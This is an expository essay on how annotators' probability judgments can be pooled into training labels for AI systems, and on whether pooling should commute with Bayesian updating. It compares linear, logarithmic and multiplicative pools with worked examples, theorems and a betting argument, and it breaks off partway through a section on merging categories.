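# Should pooling annotators' beliefs commute with updating on new evidence?

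## Annotators, pooled targets and Bayesian updating

Developers of AI systems often ask several people to judge the same item, merge their answers into one target, and train a model on that target. An annotator is a person whose judgments a developer uses to train or evaluate a model. Annotators disagree, perhaps because one of them made a mistake, the item is hard, or they want different things from the model. Merging their answers requires a pooling rule, a function that turns several probability distributions over the same options into one. Researchers have compared such rules since at least the 1960s.

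Beliefs also change with new evidence, and Bayes' rule is the standard account of how they should change. A developer can pool annotators' beliefs before or after updating on evidence, and the order can alter the result. External Bayesianity is the requirement that both orders give the same result when the evidence is shared. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) credits this requirement to a 1964 proposal by Madansky.

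### One item in a labelling pipeline

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe to take together, and the chatbot says they are. A developer asks two annotators how likely the answer is to be correct. One says 0.8 and the other says 0.2. The developer merges the two figures, trains a classifier on the result to catch wrong medical answers, and deploys it. Three months later, a regulator publishes a study of the combination. By then, the system may have kept only the merged target or the model trained on it, and not the annotators' separate figures. The developer can adjust the merged figure using the study, or go back to the annotators, show them the study and merge their revised figures.

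Few pipelines collect probabilities like these. Annotators usually pick an option, and the developer has to decide how to combine the picks. MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between pairs of chatbot responses, has four annotations for each comparison, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Suppose that on one comparison two annotators prefer response A, one prefers B and one declares a tie. For its training data, *ResponseRank* (2025) draws one of the four annotations at random, to imitate how such data is usually collected, and ignores ties, so this comparison would enter training as A half the time, as B a quarter of the time, and otherwise not at all. For evaluation it uses a majority vote, which here favours A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each side half of every tie, which makes 2.5 votes against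 1.5, or 0.625 for A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses a dataset with the same make-up, leaves ties out and takes the share of the remaining votes, 0.67. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had three annotators judge every item and discarded the 15% of instances on which their preferences conflicted, a policy that would delete this comparison.

The figures 0.625 and 0.67 are soft labels, which are training targets that are probability distributions rather than single classes. They preserve some of the disagreement that a majority vote erases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says that many prominent deployments nonetheless take the majority vote and treat dissenting labels as noise.

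A developer can also delay the merging until after some of the learning. Chatbot training usually involves a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score responses, and a developer could fit one reward model per annotator and merge the scores. PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models stand in for people, does something similar. Each model scores the available responses, the higher-scoring response in a pair gets that model's vote, and the votes go into a soft label. The developer could wait even longer, training a separate policy for each annotator and then mixing the policies. A policy is the trained model's assignment of a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

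The last opportunity to pool is at the output. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement, with one task to predict the distribution of labels for an item and another to predict which label a particular annotator would give. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, used the second task to solve the first. They had large language models predict each annotator's label from examples, then merged the predictions into soft labels, with competitive results. Such a system keeps the individual views separate through training, so a developer who later learns something new can still update each of them. If the labels were instead merged by majority vote at the start, the developer can do this only if someone has kept the original annotations.

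### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

The first annotator's 0.8 measures how confident the annotator is that the chatbot's answer is correct. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence. It is not a frequency, because the answer is either correct or not. A soft label of 0.8 may instead be a vote share, as when eight of ten annotators are certain of one answer and two are certain of the other. Whether a vote share should be treated like a credence depends on what the votes express.

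Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 and 0.2 to odds of 1 to 4. Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives it, is then

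posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the regulator's study found no harm, and that this finding is four times as likely if the combination is safe as if it is dangerous. The first annotator's odds that the combination is safe rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94. The second annotator's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1−p), and updating adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to them. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each added bit doubles the odds. In an example from Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule*, a traveller does not know which of two friends, Andrew or Betty, is coming to the airport. A blue car is twice as likely if the driver is Andrew. If the driver is Betty, a honk is four times as likely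 and an early arrival is twice as likely. The traveller starts from even odds and observes all three, which adds −1, +2 and +1 bits to the log-odds for Betty. The total is +2 bits, or a probability of 0.8 that the driver is Betty.

The amount added does not depend on the person's prior. The study raises one annotator's probability by 0.14 and the other's by 0.30, but it raises the log-odds of both by exactly two bits. This holds as long as they agree on the likelihood ratio, as people who disagree about a hypothesis often can. The Encyclopedia entry points out that scientists often design experiments so that the probability of each result under each hypothesis is known in advance. Annotators have a common likelihood when they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Having seen the same document does not guarantee this, because two annotators can read one study and disagree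 about whether its method would have detected the harm.

The procedure is the same with more than two options. Dietrich and List represent a piece of information by a function L that gives each option x a positive number, the likelihood of the information if x is true. Updating multiplies each probability P(x) by L(x) and rescales the products so they sum to one.

### Three pooling rules

The linear pool is the weighted average of the annotators' probabilities:

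P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x),

where the weights are not negative and sum to one. A developer might give everyone the same weight, or more to those with greater competence. The logarithmic pool, also known as geometric pooling, takes a weighted geometric mean instead, again with weights that sum to one:

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ.

The constant c rescales the results so that they add up to one, which geometric means generally fail to do by themselves. The multiplicative pool drops the weights, or rather sets every one of them to one:

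P(x) = c × P₁(x) × … × Pₙ(x).

In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues defend this last formula, which they call upco, as a shortcut for someone who learns what other people believe without hearing their evidence.

The table applies the three rules to the pair of annotators above and to a pair who agree, with equal weights in the first two rules. The last column uses an example from Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2025), in which three epidemiologists give probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 that polio will be gone by 2030.

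| Pooling rule | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| Multiplicative | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

On a question with two answers, the logarithmic pool averages the annotators' log-odds, while the multiplicative pool adds them. A report of 0.8 has log-odds of +2 bits and a report of 0.2 has −2, so the average and the sum are both zero, and both pools give a probability of 0.5. For two reports of 0.8, the logarithmic pool gives +2 bits, which is 0.8 again, but the multiplicative pool gives +4 bits, or odds of 16 to 1. The linear pool averages the probabilities themselves, so it has no such simple description in log-odds.

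Easwaran and colleagues imagine two spectators at a horse race, each with a credence of 0.8 that horse A won. They argue that each should become more confident on comparing notes, since each has found a somewhat reliable second witness who saw the same thing. Multiplying their credences and renormalizing gives a pool of about 0.94. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) uses a result of Dietrich's about opinions on objective chances to explain that this formula in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. The argument therefore requires the second person to have evidence that the first lacks. If both annotators read the same package leaflet and nothing else, the second 0.8 adds no evidence, and a pool of 0.94 counts the leaflet twice. For this reason, Dietrich and List choose between the logarithmic and the multiplicative pool according to whether the individuals' information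 is shared or private.

An annotator who ticks "correct" has, read literally, reported a probability of 1. The equal-weight linear pool of such reports is the share of votes, so a soft label built from vote counts is a linear pool. The other two rules fail when annotators are certain of different answers. If one reports 1 and another 0, every option's product is zero, so the products can't be rescaled to sum to 1. Dietrich and List therefore restrict both rules to people who give every option some positive probability. A developer who wants to apply them to hard votes must first decide how much confidence a vote expresses, for example by treating each tick as a probability of 0.9.

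Chatbot reward models also learn from comparisons through log-odds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how a developer first trains a language model on examples of good responses, then has annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and fits a reward model r to the comparisons. The developer usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. A preference probability of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), and an even split to no gap. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences. In the last stage, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high rewards,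 with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Where the annotators disagree, fitting a single reward function already pools their judgments, even if nobody chose a pooling rule.

### Four kinds of new evidence

A developer can show the regulator's study to everyone. If the annotators agree on its likelihood ratio, each adds the same two bits, and the developer could equally add two bits to the pooled figure. External Bayesianity concerns evidence of this kind.

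Suppose instead that one annotator had looked the medicines up in a pharmacist's handbook before answering. The handbook entry is private evidence, meaning evidence that one annotator has used and the others have not. That annotator's report already reflects the entry, so a developer who circulated it and then updated every report on it would count it twice for that annotator. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) draws the corresponding formal distinction for two inputs, between requiring that pooling commute with updating both by a common likelihood and requiring that it commute with updating only one.

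Some evidence is about the annotators themselves. A developer might include test questions with known answers and find that the first annotator gets nine in ten right and the second only five in ten. These scores are not evidence about the two medicines, but they are a reason to trust the first annotator's report more. Other evidence bears on both the question and the reliability of the people answering it. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, who are estimating whether a horse will win today. Daniel thought it very likely that the same horse won yesterday, Fang thought it very unlikely, and the newspaper reports that it won. The report is evidence about today's race, and it also shows that Daniel's estimate for yesterday's race was more accurate.

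The most common addition to a dataset is more labels, which fit none of these descriptions exactly. Suppose a third annotator judges the chatbot's answer and reports 0.8, alongside the earlier 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, the linear pool rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the logarithmic pool to 0.61, because the new annotator gets a third of the weight and the other two drop from a half to a third each. The multiplicative pool rises to 0.8, as it would after learning a fact with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. Whether another opinion should count for as much as a fact depends on what the opinion was based on.

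Suppose the pipeline averages probabilities, as vote-share soft labels do, and the regulator's study arrives. Updating the pooled figure of 0.5 gives 0.80. Showing the study to both annotators first changes their reports to 0.94 and 0.5, which average 0.72. Only the order of pooling and updating differs between the two calculations. Should a developer require a rule that gives the same result in either order, and what would the developer have to give up to get one? Does the requirement still make sense when the evidence is private, when it shows that an annotator is unreliable, or when the labels record what annotators want as well as what they believe?

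## What external Bayesianity requires, and the arguments for it

With the linear pool, the two annotators' reports led to 0.80 or 0.72, depending on whether the developer averaged them before or after the regulator's study. An externally Bayesian rule always gives the same result in either order when the evidence is shared.

### The definition

Let f₁, …, fₙ be the annotators' distributions over the options and T the pooling rule. Let L be the common likelihood, so that L(x) is the probability of the evidence if option x is true. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, use Madansky's term for a rule that leads to the same final distribution in either order. Written out, the requirement is that for all distributions f₁, …, fₙ and every common likelihood L,

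T(L·f₁/c₁, …, L·fₙ/cₙ) = L·T(f₁, …, fₙ)/c.

On the left, each annotator updates and the developer then pools the results (update-then-pool). On the right, the developer pools first and then updates the pooled distribution (pool-then-update). The divisors make every distribution sum to one. Annotator i's divisor cᵢ, the sum of L(x)fᵢ(x) over the options, is also the probability annotator i gave the evidence before seeing it.

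The linear pool gives two answers because the annotators' cᵢ differ. Suppose the study had a 0.8 chance of finding no harm if the combination is safe and a 0.2 chance if it is dangerous, a likelihood ratio of 4. The first annotator gave this finding a probability of 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the second gave it 0.32. Their updated reports are 0.94 and 0.5. Averaging these with equal weights gives 0.72, but using weights of 0.68 and 0.32 gives 0.80, the same as updating the original average. Updating the average therefore amounts to giving the first annotator more weight for having thought the finding more likely, while averaging the updated reports weights both annotators equally.

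| Pooling rule | Pool-then-update | Update-then-pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Multiplicative | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The other two rows are easier to follow in log-odds. The study adds two bits to each annotator's log-odds. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, so its result also rises by two bits and is 0.80 in both orders. The multiplicative pool adds them, so its result rises by four bits if the annotators update first, which counts the study twice.

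External Bayesianity requires every annotator to receive the evidence and to agree on its likelihood, L. If one annotator takes the study's likelihood ratio to be 4 and another, who distrusts its method, takes it to be 1, the developer has no single L to apply to the pooled figure. T must also be the same function, weights included, whether pooling comes before or after updating, so the definition does not allow a developer to reweight the annotators in light of the evidence. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, shows that when a group's members share a likelihood for some data, only the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian under certain regularity conditions.

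### Evidence that excludes options and evidence that shifts the odds

Some evidence rules out options entirely. Suppose the two annotators assign probabilities to three options: the combination is safe, it harms some patients, or it harms everyone. One annotator assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other assigns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Both then learn that many people have taken the two medicines together without trouble, which rules out the last option. Each annotator updates by setting the probability of that option to 0 and rescaling the others to sum to 1. In terms of the definition, L is 1 for the remaining options and 0 for the excluded one.

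The linear pool fails even here. Pooling first gives "safe" a probability of 0.53, and updating first gives it 0.5. The logarithmic and multiplicative pools give 0.5 in both orders. The multiplicative pool failed with the study because counting a likelihood ratio of 4 twice turns it into 16, but it passes this test because an event's likelihoods are 0 or 1, which stay the same when squared.

Writers differ over which version they call external Bayesianity. Elkin and Pettigrew state it for events, so they list the whole multiplicative family as satisfying it. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, call the event version Conditionalization and reserve Madansky's term, external Bayesianity, for the version with general likelihoods. They also describe a rule that shows how weak the event version is. The group chooses a distribution in advance and changes it only by removing options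 to which every member gives zero probability. This rule commutes with learning events, yet if every member's confidence in some option rose from 0.2 to 0.9, the group's probability for it would not change.

A developer usually needs the stronger version. In *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019), Dietrich imagines a group that assigns probabilities only to kinds of weather and then hears a forecast of rain on the radio. The forecast is not a kind of weather, so the group can't update simply by ruling out kinds of weather. But a forecast of rain is more probable if rain is coming, so the group can update on that likelihood. Similarly, annotators judge whether the chatbot's answer is correct, but nobody asks them how likely a regulator is to publish a reassuring study.

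Evidence can also be unclear. Suppose the annotators see only a blurred scan of the study's summary, which appears to report no harm. They can't treat "the study found no harm" as certain, because they might have misread it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning. Each annotator assigns new probabilities to the possible readings and keeps the old probability of everything else given each reading.

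It is less obvious what it means for several people to receive the same unclear evidence. Suppose both annotators are 90% sure, after seeing the scan, that the study found no harm. The first gave that finding a probability of 0.68 beforehand, so the scan multiplied its odds by about 4. The second gave it 0.32, so the scan multiplied its odds by about 19. The annotators now agree on the probability, but they treated the scan as evidence of very different strength.

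Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, shows that when the options are discrete, external Bayesianity is equivalent to commuting with Jeffrey conditioning if we define the evidence by the ratios of new to old odds, but not if we define it by the new probabilities. Russell and colleagues make the same distinction by comparing evidence to an instruction. People with different priors can receive the same instruction to halve the ratio between two probabilities, and its effect on each person's probabilities depends on their prior. External Bayesianity therefore extends to blurred scans, as long as the annotators agree on how far the scan should shift the odds.

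### One Bayesian, seen from outside

Madansky proposed the requirement in *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a 1964 paper for RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's summary describes the requirement as an axiom of group rationality, under which the group's decisions look to an outsider like those of a Bayesian. The members may disagree as much as they like in private, but the group's announced probabilities must respond to evidence as a single Bayesian's would.

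A group that averages its members' probabilities fails this test. Suppose an outsider hears the group announce 0.5, reads the study, and then hears the group announce 0.72. The outsider can work out that a single Bayesian would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 to make that move, but the study's ratio is 4. Two annotators who both began at 0.5 would also have announced 0.5, but they would have moved to 0.80. The outsider therefore cannot predict the group's response from its announced probability and the evidence.

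According to Dietrich, anyone who accepts the Bayesian account of belief should regard this failure as "a death penalty for the averaging rule". Such a severe verdict needs an argument for why pooled beliefs should resemble one person's.

### The arbitrary schedule

Genest and colleagues describe a panel of experts who must decide whether to combine their opinions before or after learning the outcome of an experiment. The experts' initial opinions and the outcome are the same in either case, and the timing is not evidence about the question. If only a difference in evidence can justify a difference in conclusions, the timing should not affect the panel's answer.

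Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which it matters whether pooling commutes with updating. A company's product has injured people, and the board is liable if its collective credence that this would happen was above some threshold. An investigator has the directors' earlier opinions and the evidence they received. If the pooling rule does not commute with updating, the board's liability might depend on whether the investigator pools or updates first. Even if both orders give a credence above the threshold, one may give a higher credence, which may call for a more severe rebuke.

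A defender of averaging could deny that the two procedures use the same information. A pooled figure of 0.5 could come from reports of 0.8 and 0.2 or from two reports of 0.5, and a developer who pools first may lose that detail. The defender could suggest that 0.72 is lower than 0.80 because it takes account of the annotators' disagreement, but would then have to explain why disagreement should reduce confidence after the study when it made no difference to the average before. Nothing in the averaging formula explains this, since it produces 0.72 only by resetting the annotators to equal weights after the study.

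The developer could also remove the arbitrariness by fixing the order in advance. Always updating first would mean going back to the annotators with each new piece of evidence, which is rarely practical once a dataset is complete. Always pooling first is easier, but the result still depends on when the labels are collected. Annotators have already learned from leaflets, training and the news, so if the developer collected the labels three months later, the annotators would already have updated on the study.

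Practical needs often determine whether researchers pool or update first. For *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Dong, Liao and colleagues interviewed eight experts about how steel moved through the US economy in 2012. They merged the experts' distributions, giving more weight to those who did better on test questions, and then updated the result on data from the US Geological Survey and the World Steel Association. They pooled first because Bayesian inference needs a single prior. If the pooling rule is externally Bayesian and the weights stay fixed, updating the eight priors separately and then pooling the results would give the same answer. With a linear pool, the order can change the answer, so researchers would have to justify their choice.

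If the result depends on the order, whoever sets the schedule can also influence it. Suppose the developer shows users an answer without a warning only if its pooled probability of being correct exceeds 0.75, and an upcoming study will have a likelihood ratio of 4 either for or against the answer. If the developer averages the two reports before the study, the pooled probability will end at 0.80 or 0.20. If the developer averages them afterwards, it will end at 0.72 or 0.28. A manager who wants the answer shown without a warning can choose to average first without knowing what the study will find, because the answer can pass only on that schedule. With the logarithmic pool, the probability ends at 0.80 or 0.20 on either schedule, so the manager gains nothing by choosing.

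This worry matters only if someone controls the schedule and cares about the result. A neutral party could prevent the manipulation by fixing the schedule in advance, without changing the pooling rule. A commuting rule would stop only one kind of manipulation, because the manager might still choose the annotators, set their weights or decide which studies to circulate.

### Losing money whatever happens

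Russell and colleagues give an argument based on betting. The board of an imaginary company, Acme, consists of two equal blocs. One bloc gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other bloc reverses the figures. Everyone considers the two outcomes independent. The board bets according to its average credence.

A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs give this a probability of 5/9, so the average is also 5/9 and the expected profit is about $560. The board accepts. A year later, the anvil factory fails. The broker then offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails as well. One bloc gives this a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3, so the average is 1/2 and the expected profit is $500. The board accepts again.

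Exactly one of the two bets will pay, so the board has spent $38,000 to receive $37,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a second bet on the balloon factory succeeding, with the same result. The board would lose $1,000 even if the broker had announced the whole plan beforehand. No individual member would lose in every case, because each would refuse one of the two possible second bets.

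The argument has three premises: the group acts on its pooled probabilities, it accepts any bet that is favourable according to those probabilities, and a rule is bad if it commits a group to a certain loss. The second premise is open to doubt, since a board that foresaw the loss could decline the bet. But the board would then be acting on something other than its pooled probabilities, and the rule was supposed to settle how it bets.

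The board's mistake is to average twice. Its original averages give a probability of 5/18 to the anvil factory failing and the balloon factory succeeding, and 4/18 to both failing, so if the anvil factory fails, the balloon factory has a 4/9 chance of failing. At that probability the second bet is worth about $16,400, so a board that had updated its original averages would have refused to pay $18,000 for it.

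The betting argument therefore counts against the linear pool only when a group averages again after the annotators have revised their opinions. A group that averages once and then updates the average bets as a single Bayesian would. A developer who trains on averaged labels, never consults the annotators again and updates the pooled figures on later evidence is equally safe. The logarithmic pool is safe even when the group pools again, but it gives each of the four combinations of outcomes a probability of 1/4, so the board refuses the first bet, which every member wants to take.

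Dietrich points out that a bookmaker could also exploit a group that fails to update on something only one member has learned. But he proves that no pooling rule responds correctly to both shared and private evidence when the evidence takes the form of general likelihoods. If the betting argument carries over to evidence of that form, a bookmaker could exploit a group using any pooling rule, so the possibility of a certain loss is not enough reason to reject one.

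Nobody places bets against a training target, but Elkin and Pettigrew also cite an argument for Bayes' rule that doesn't involve betting, which is that updating by it maximises expected accuracy. Judged by the pooled prior of 0.5, the probability with the highest expected accuracy after the study is 0.80. Using 0.72 instead raises the expected squared error by about 0.006. This loss is small and matters only to someone who accepts the pooled prior as the standard for judging accuracy.

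### Whose belief is a training target?

Acme's directors make decisions together, and Russell and colleagues stipulate that they share the goal of making as much money as possible. Annotators typically work separately and may never learn what the developer does with their labels, so calling the average of their answers a group's belief is a stretch.

Elkin and Pettigrew distinguish several purposes of pooling, including summarising a range of views for a policymaker and choosing an action on a group's behalf. If a developer wants the target to summarise what the annotators think, the correct target after the study is their current average credence, 0.72. Updating their old average gives 0.80, which is not the average of the opinions they now hold. For this purpose the developer should update first, and it doesn't matter that pooling first would give a different answer.

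A developer may instead want to know whether the chatbot's answer is correct. In that case the belief that matters is the developer's own, and the annotators' reports are evidence. The developer should reason coherently about that evidence, but a formula for pooling the reports need not be coherent in the way a person's beliefs should be.

Statisticians call this approach supra-Bayesian. Whoever merges the opinions starts with a model of how probable each set of reports is under each hypothesis, then treats the actual reports as observations and applies Bayes' rule (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*). Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, defends this approach with three worked examples in which the right response to a pair of expert opinions depends on how the experts are related.

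A developer can reason perfectly in this way and still have no externally Bayesian pooling rule. Suppose the developer and both annotators began with even odds, each annotator had separate evidence, and the annotators report 0.94 and 0.5. If neither has seen the regulator's study, the reports reflect four bits and zero bits of evidence, and the developer should believe the answer is correct with probability 0.94. If both have seen it, each report already includes the study's two bits. Their own evidence is therefore +2 and −2 bits, which cancel, and counting the study once gives 0.80. The reports are the same in both cases, so no function of the reports alone can give the right answer each time.

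If this developer knows who has read what, the evidence adds up to two bits whether the study arrives before or after the reports, so the developer's final belief is the same. Dietrich objects that this is the belief of an outside planner, not of the group. The objection is serious if a board must answer for its collective opinion, but it need not concern a developer who only wants accurate labels.

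The model is hard to obtain. Koliander and colleagues note that calculating the ideal combined distribution generally requires knowing the individuals' priors and likelihoods and any dependence between their data, whereas ordinary pooling requires only their reports. A developer who hires annotators through a crowdsourcing site is unlikely to know which of them read the same package leaflet. In many pipelines nobody attempts the calculation, and the merged label goes straight into training.

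Such a pipeline can easily use both orders at once. Suppose half of a dataset's labels predate the regulator's study, and the developer updates their averages when the study appears. The other half come from annotators who have read it. With the linear pool, two copies of the same question, judged by people with the same initial opinions, would enter training with targets of 0.80 and 0.72. The model would then learn from a difference that reflects only when the developer collected the labels.

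## Which pooling rules commute, and what they give up

With the logarithmic pool, both halves of that dataset would have had a target of 0.80. The proof is short. When annotator i updates, fᵢ(x) becomes L(x)fᵢ(x)/cᵢ. The logarithmic pool raises each of these figures to the power of the annotator's weight and multiplies them, which gives

L(x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × f₁(x)^w₁ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ / (c₁^w₁ × … × cₙ^wₙ).

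The divisor is the same for every option, so it cancels when the developer rescales the results to sum to one. This leaves the old pool multiplied by L(x) to the power of the summed weights. If the weights sum to one, that factor is L(x), the same factor that updating the old pool would apply.

If the weights sum to a number other than one, the rule raises the evidence's likelihood ratio to the power of that sum. The multiplicative pool counted the regulator's study twice because its weights sum to two, and weights that sum to one half would turn the study's likelihood ratio of 4 into 2. Only the sum matters, so the rule commutes with updating whether two annotators have equal weights of 0.5 or weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

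### A common shift

On a yes/no question, shared evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. With more options, it shifts everyone's log-ratio between any two options by the same amount. For example, if it lowers "dangerous" by three bits relative to "fine" for one annotator, it does so for every annotator.

Each annotator's beliefs can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the log-ratios between the options' probabilities. Shared evidence moves every point the same distance in the same direction, and external Bayesianity requires the pooled point to move the same way. Mathematicians call this property equivariance under a common shift.

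For a yes/no question, the map is a line. Suppose three annotators give odds of 1:4, 2:1 and 8:1 that an answer is correct, or −2, +1 and +3 bits. The equal-weight logarithmic pool takes the mean, +0.67 bits, which is a probability of 0.61. The regulator's study moves the annotators to 0, +3 and +5, so the mean rises by two bits. The median also rises by two bits, from +1 to +3, as do the highest figure, the lowest figure and the midpoint between those two. Rules that select any of these are therefore externally Bayesian too.

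The median is especially easy to use. Log-odds rise with probability, so with an odd number of annotators, the one who gave the median probability also has the median log-odds. A developer can therefore take the middle probability, here 0.67, and the pooling will commute with updating. With an even number, the developer must average the two middle figures as log-odds, because averaging them as probabilities would fail to commute, as the linear pool does.

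### What singles out the logarithmic pool

The uniqueness theorem that Genest proved in 1984 therefore needs a further condition, which this section calls locality. Statisticians know it as the likelihood principle. A rule is local if the pooled probability of an option, before rescaling, depends only on the probabilities that the annotators gave to that option:

T(f₁, …, fₙ)(x) = c × h(f₁(x), …, fₙ(x)).

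If a pooling rule is local, the pooled ratio of "fine" to "rude" cannot depend on how the annotators divided the remaining probability among other options. The linear pool is local too. For continuous quantities, Genest's theorem shows that the only local and externally Bayesian rules are logarithmic pools with non-negative weights that sum to one.

Labels are usually discrete. The 1986 theorem by Genest and colleagues covers many discrete cases and also weakens locality by letting the function h differ from option to option. As Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, state the result, the rules that qualify have the form

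T(f₁, …, fₙ)(x) = c × g(x) × f₁(x)^w₁ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ,

where g is a fixed positive function and the weights sum to one but may be negative. The theorem requires that the possibilities divide into at least four groups of non-negligible size, which for a list of labels means at least four labels.

A proof sketch for a finite list of options shows where each condition is used. By locality, the pooled ratio of two options, x and y, depends only on the probabilities that the annotators gave to x and y. Suppose everyone receives evidence that is equally likely under x and y but not under the other options. External Bayesianity requires the pooled ratio to stay the same. But for each annotator, the evidence multiplies the probabilities of x and y by a single factor that depends on how that annotator had divided the rest among the other options. The sketch needs four options because, with at least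 two besides x and y, the annotators can divide the rest in different ways, so these factors can vary independently. The pooled ratio can therefore depend only on each annotator's own ratio of x to y, and not on the size of the probabilities.

With a third option, z, the pooled ratio of x to z equals the pooled ratio of x to y times that of y to z, and each annotator's ratios multiply in the same way. So the function that takes the annotators' ratios to the pooled ratio must take products to products. Under the theorem's regularity conditions, which exclude highly irregular functions, only products of powers of the annotators' ratios do this, up to a constant. Evidence that doubles every annotator's ratio must double the pooled ratio, so the powers sum to one. The constants make up g. If h is the same for every option, then options with identical probabilities must receive equal pooled probabilities,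 which makes g constant and leaves the logarithmic pool.

The factor g lets the developer add a standing opinion or smooth the result, as Koliander and colleagues suggest. Pooling with g still commutes with updating because the order of multiplication makes no difference. But g can move the pool away from an opinion that all the annotators share. If g is three times as large for "incorrect" as for "correct", two annotators who both give "correct" a probability of 0.8 produce a pool of 0.57. Koliander and colleagues note that requiring the pool to match a unanimous opinion removes g.

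A rule with negative weights can commute and still give a hypothesis a probability below one half when every annotator thinks it probable. For example, with weights of 2 and −1, annotators at +1 and +3 bits produce a pool of −1 bit. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, rules out negative weights because if everyone considers one hypothesis less probable than another, the pool should rank them the same way.

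A developer might also reject locality. Faria and Smith call it a "strong and rather arbitrary requirement", particularly when each option is a combination of several variables. Roche describes a useful rule that breaks it. The developer picks a reference option, say "fine". For each other option, the developer pools the annotators' ratios of its probability to that of "fine", using weights chosen for that option. The rule commutes as long as the weights for each option sum to one. If one annotator is a doctor and the other trains customer-service staff, the developer could follow the doctor on how likely "dangerous" is relative to "fine" and the trainer on how likely "rude" is. The linear pool doesn't allow this flexibility because, as Dietrich and List point out, if its weights vary from event to event, the pooled probabilities may no longer form a probability distribution.

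### Yes/no labels

On a yes/no question, locality excludes no pooling rules, because the probability of "yes" determines the probability of "no". The median, the highest probability and the logarithmic pool all satisfy external Bayesianity. Many labels answer yes/no questions, including comparisons between two chatbot responses and flags for unsafe content. For these labels, external Bayesianity rules out averaging probabilities but does not require averaging log-odds, so a developer has to choose among the remaining rules on other grounds.

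Resistance to manipulation is one such ground. In the example above, suppose the annotator at −2 bits wants the pooled figure to match that view. Reporting −10 bits, a probability of about 0.001, would bring the mean of the three reports to −2. The median would stay at +1 however low the annotator's report was.

Protection against strategic misreporting is harder to get with three or more options. In *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, Feys (2026) studies how investors in an automated exchange could jointly choose its pricing formula, a problem with the same mathematical structure as pooling probabilities. For three or more assets, only weighted geometric means satisfy Feys's fairness conditions. One of these conditions is analogous to locality because it makes the result for any two assets depend only on preferences about those two. Feys proves that all such rules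 are vulnerable to strategic misreporting unless a single investor decides everything. With two assets, the condition about pairs imposes no restriction, and median-type rules are both fair and safe from misreporting.

The median is robust, but it ignores most of what annotators report. Suppose five annotators vote on whether an answer is correct, and the developer treats each vote as a probability of 0.9 for the chosen side. The median is 0.9 whether the vote is five to none or three to two. The logarithmic pool gives 0.9 in the first case and 0.61 in the second. When votes are treated as probabilities in this way, a majority vote among an odd number of annotators is externally Bayesian, even though it discards the disagreement that soft labels preserve. Being externally Bayesian is therefore weak evidence that a rule makes good labels.

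### Merging categories

Suppose two annotators sort a chatbot's response into three categories. They agree on how likely it is to be "fine" but disagree about what would be wrong with it if it isn't.

| | Fine | Rude | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second annotator | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

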